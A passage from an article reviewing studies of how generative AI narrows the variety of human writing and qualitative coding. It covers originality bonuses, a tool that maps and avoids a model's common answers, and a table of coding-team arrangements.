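The good result for human revision may not transfer so well, because a final human check preserves variety only if people change what the AI produced. The people revising were told to add their own creativity, and the software blocked pasting, which made it harder to submit the AI's story unchanged. The coders in Sharma and colleagues' study also made the final decisions, but they kept nearly all of the AI's codes.

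### Rewarding people for being different

People may accept an AI's first answer because they have no reason to look for another. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this with 200 people who wrote short stories and 400 who wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Half had access to GPT-5 mini. Some participants expected bonuses for the most original work, and the others expected bonuses for good technique or clear information. But everyone who completed the same task received the same flat bonus, so the results reflect what people expected and the instructions they read.

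Among people using AI, pitches written for originality were significantly more varied than those written for quality on six of seven embedding measures. Stories showed a similar but non-significant trend. On most measures, work written with AI was still less varied than work written alone, so the promise of a reward for originality recovered only part of the lost variety.

People offered a bonus for originality still used the AI but copied less from it. In their median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% in the group rewarded for quality. The originality group spent little extra effort on prompting, which suggests that most of the added variety came from their own editing. An LLM scored their pitches slightly lower on technical quality. When Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same quality score, those written for originality were still more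 varied, so weaker writing doesn't explain the whole difference.

This experiment did not test coding or annotation, where the same reward could do harm because an annotator paid for unusual labels could earn the bonus by making mistakes. A bonus for accuracy avoids that problem, but it made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment. In open coding, a team could instead reward codes that only one person found, if a judge who doesn't know who wrote them agrees they fit the text. Checking the codes would take time, and the coders would probably agree less.

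### Showing people the AI's usual answer

A coder who sees one suggestion can't tell whether the AI would give the same one to everyone. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that shows where a model's answers cluster. It asks the model the same question 12 times, places the answers on a map and colours the most crowded area yellow. A slider then makes the model avoid that area by penalising common phrases and subtracting the word preferences of a smaller model.

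In creative tasks, the stronger of the slider's two tested settings nearly doubled the average distance from the model's usual answer, from 0.27 to 0.50. The abstract calls this kind of increase a gain in "semantic diversity", but the distance between the new answers rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. The distance between answers matters more for a team, because coders who all avoid the same obvious answer could still choose the same alternative. Across all task types, a score for relevance to the request fell from 0.56 without the slider to 0.48 at the stronger setting. That drop is more serious in coding, where the obvious code may be the right one.

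Sixteen people rated the texts from the strong setting as more coherent and useful than the model's ordinary answers. The raters did not use the tool to produce their own work, and none of the tasks was coding or annotation, so the study does not show whether the display makes people's work more varied.

The map itself could reduce variety if people mistake common answers for the best ones. Before Khan and Wester explained it, six of the 16 participants thought the yellow area marked the best answers, and only four understood that it marked common ones. Users could make the same mistake with a coding tool that reports how often a model suggests each code. A label such as "common answer, not necessarily the best" might help, but it would need testing.

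### Five arrangements for a coding team

The table compares five arrangements for two people doing open coding, before they discuss their codes. The measured figures come from the small CoAIcoder experiment, in which the differences in total time were not significant. The inferred entries are predictions. For late suggestions, the prediction about agreement is based partly on *iSight*, in which pathologists agreed somewhat more after revising their answers in response to an AI's. "Several sources" means each coder gets suggestions from a different mix of models and personas.

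| Arrangement | Agreement (kappa) | Range (distinct codes) | Total time, including discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Measured: 0.16 | Measured: 14.9 | Measured: 57 minutes |
| Separate models | Measured: 0.16 | Measured: 14.0 | Measured: 55 minutes |
| Shared model | Measured: 0.29–0.31 | Measured: 9.9–10.5 | Measured: 47–49 minutes, or about 65 by the clock if the coders work in turn |
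| Late suggestions | Inferred: slightly higher than without AI | Inferred: at least as wide as without AI if coders only add codes; narrower if they replace their own | Inferred: longer than without AI |
| Several sources | Inferred: lower than with a shared model | Inferred: wider than with a shared model, and perhaps as wide as without AI | Inferred: longer than with a shared model, because coders agree less and have more to discuss |
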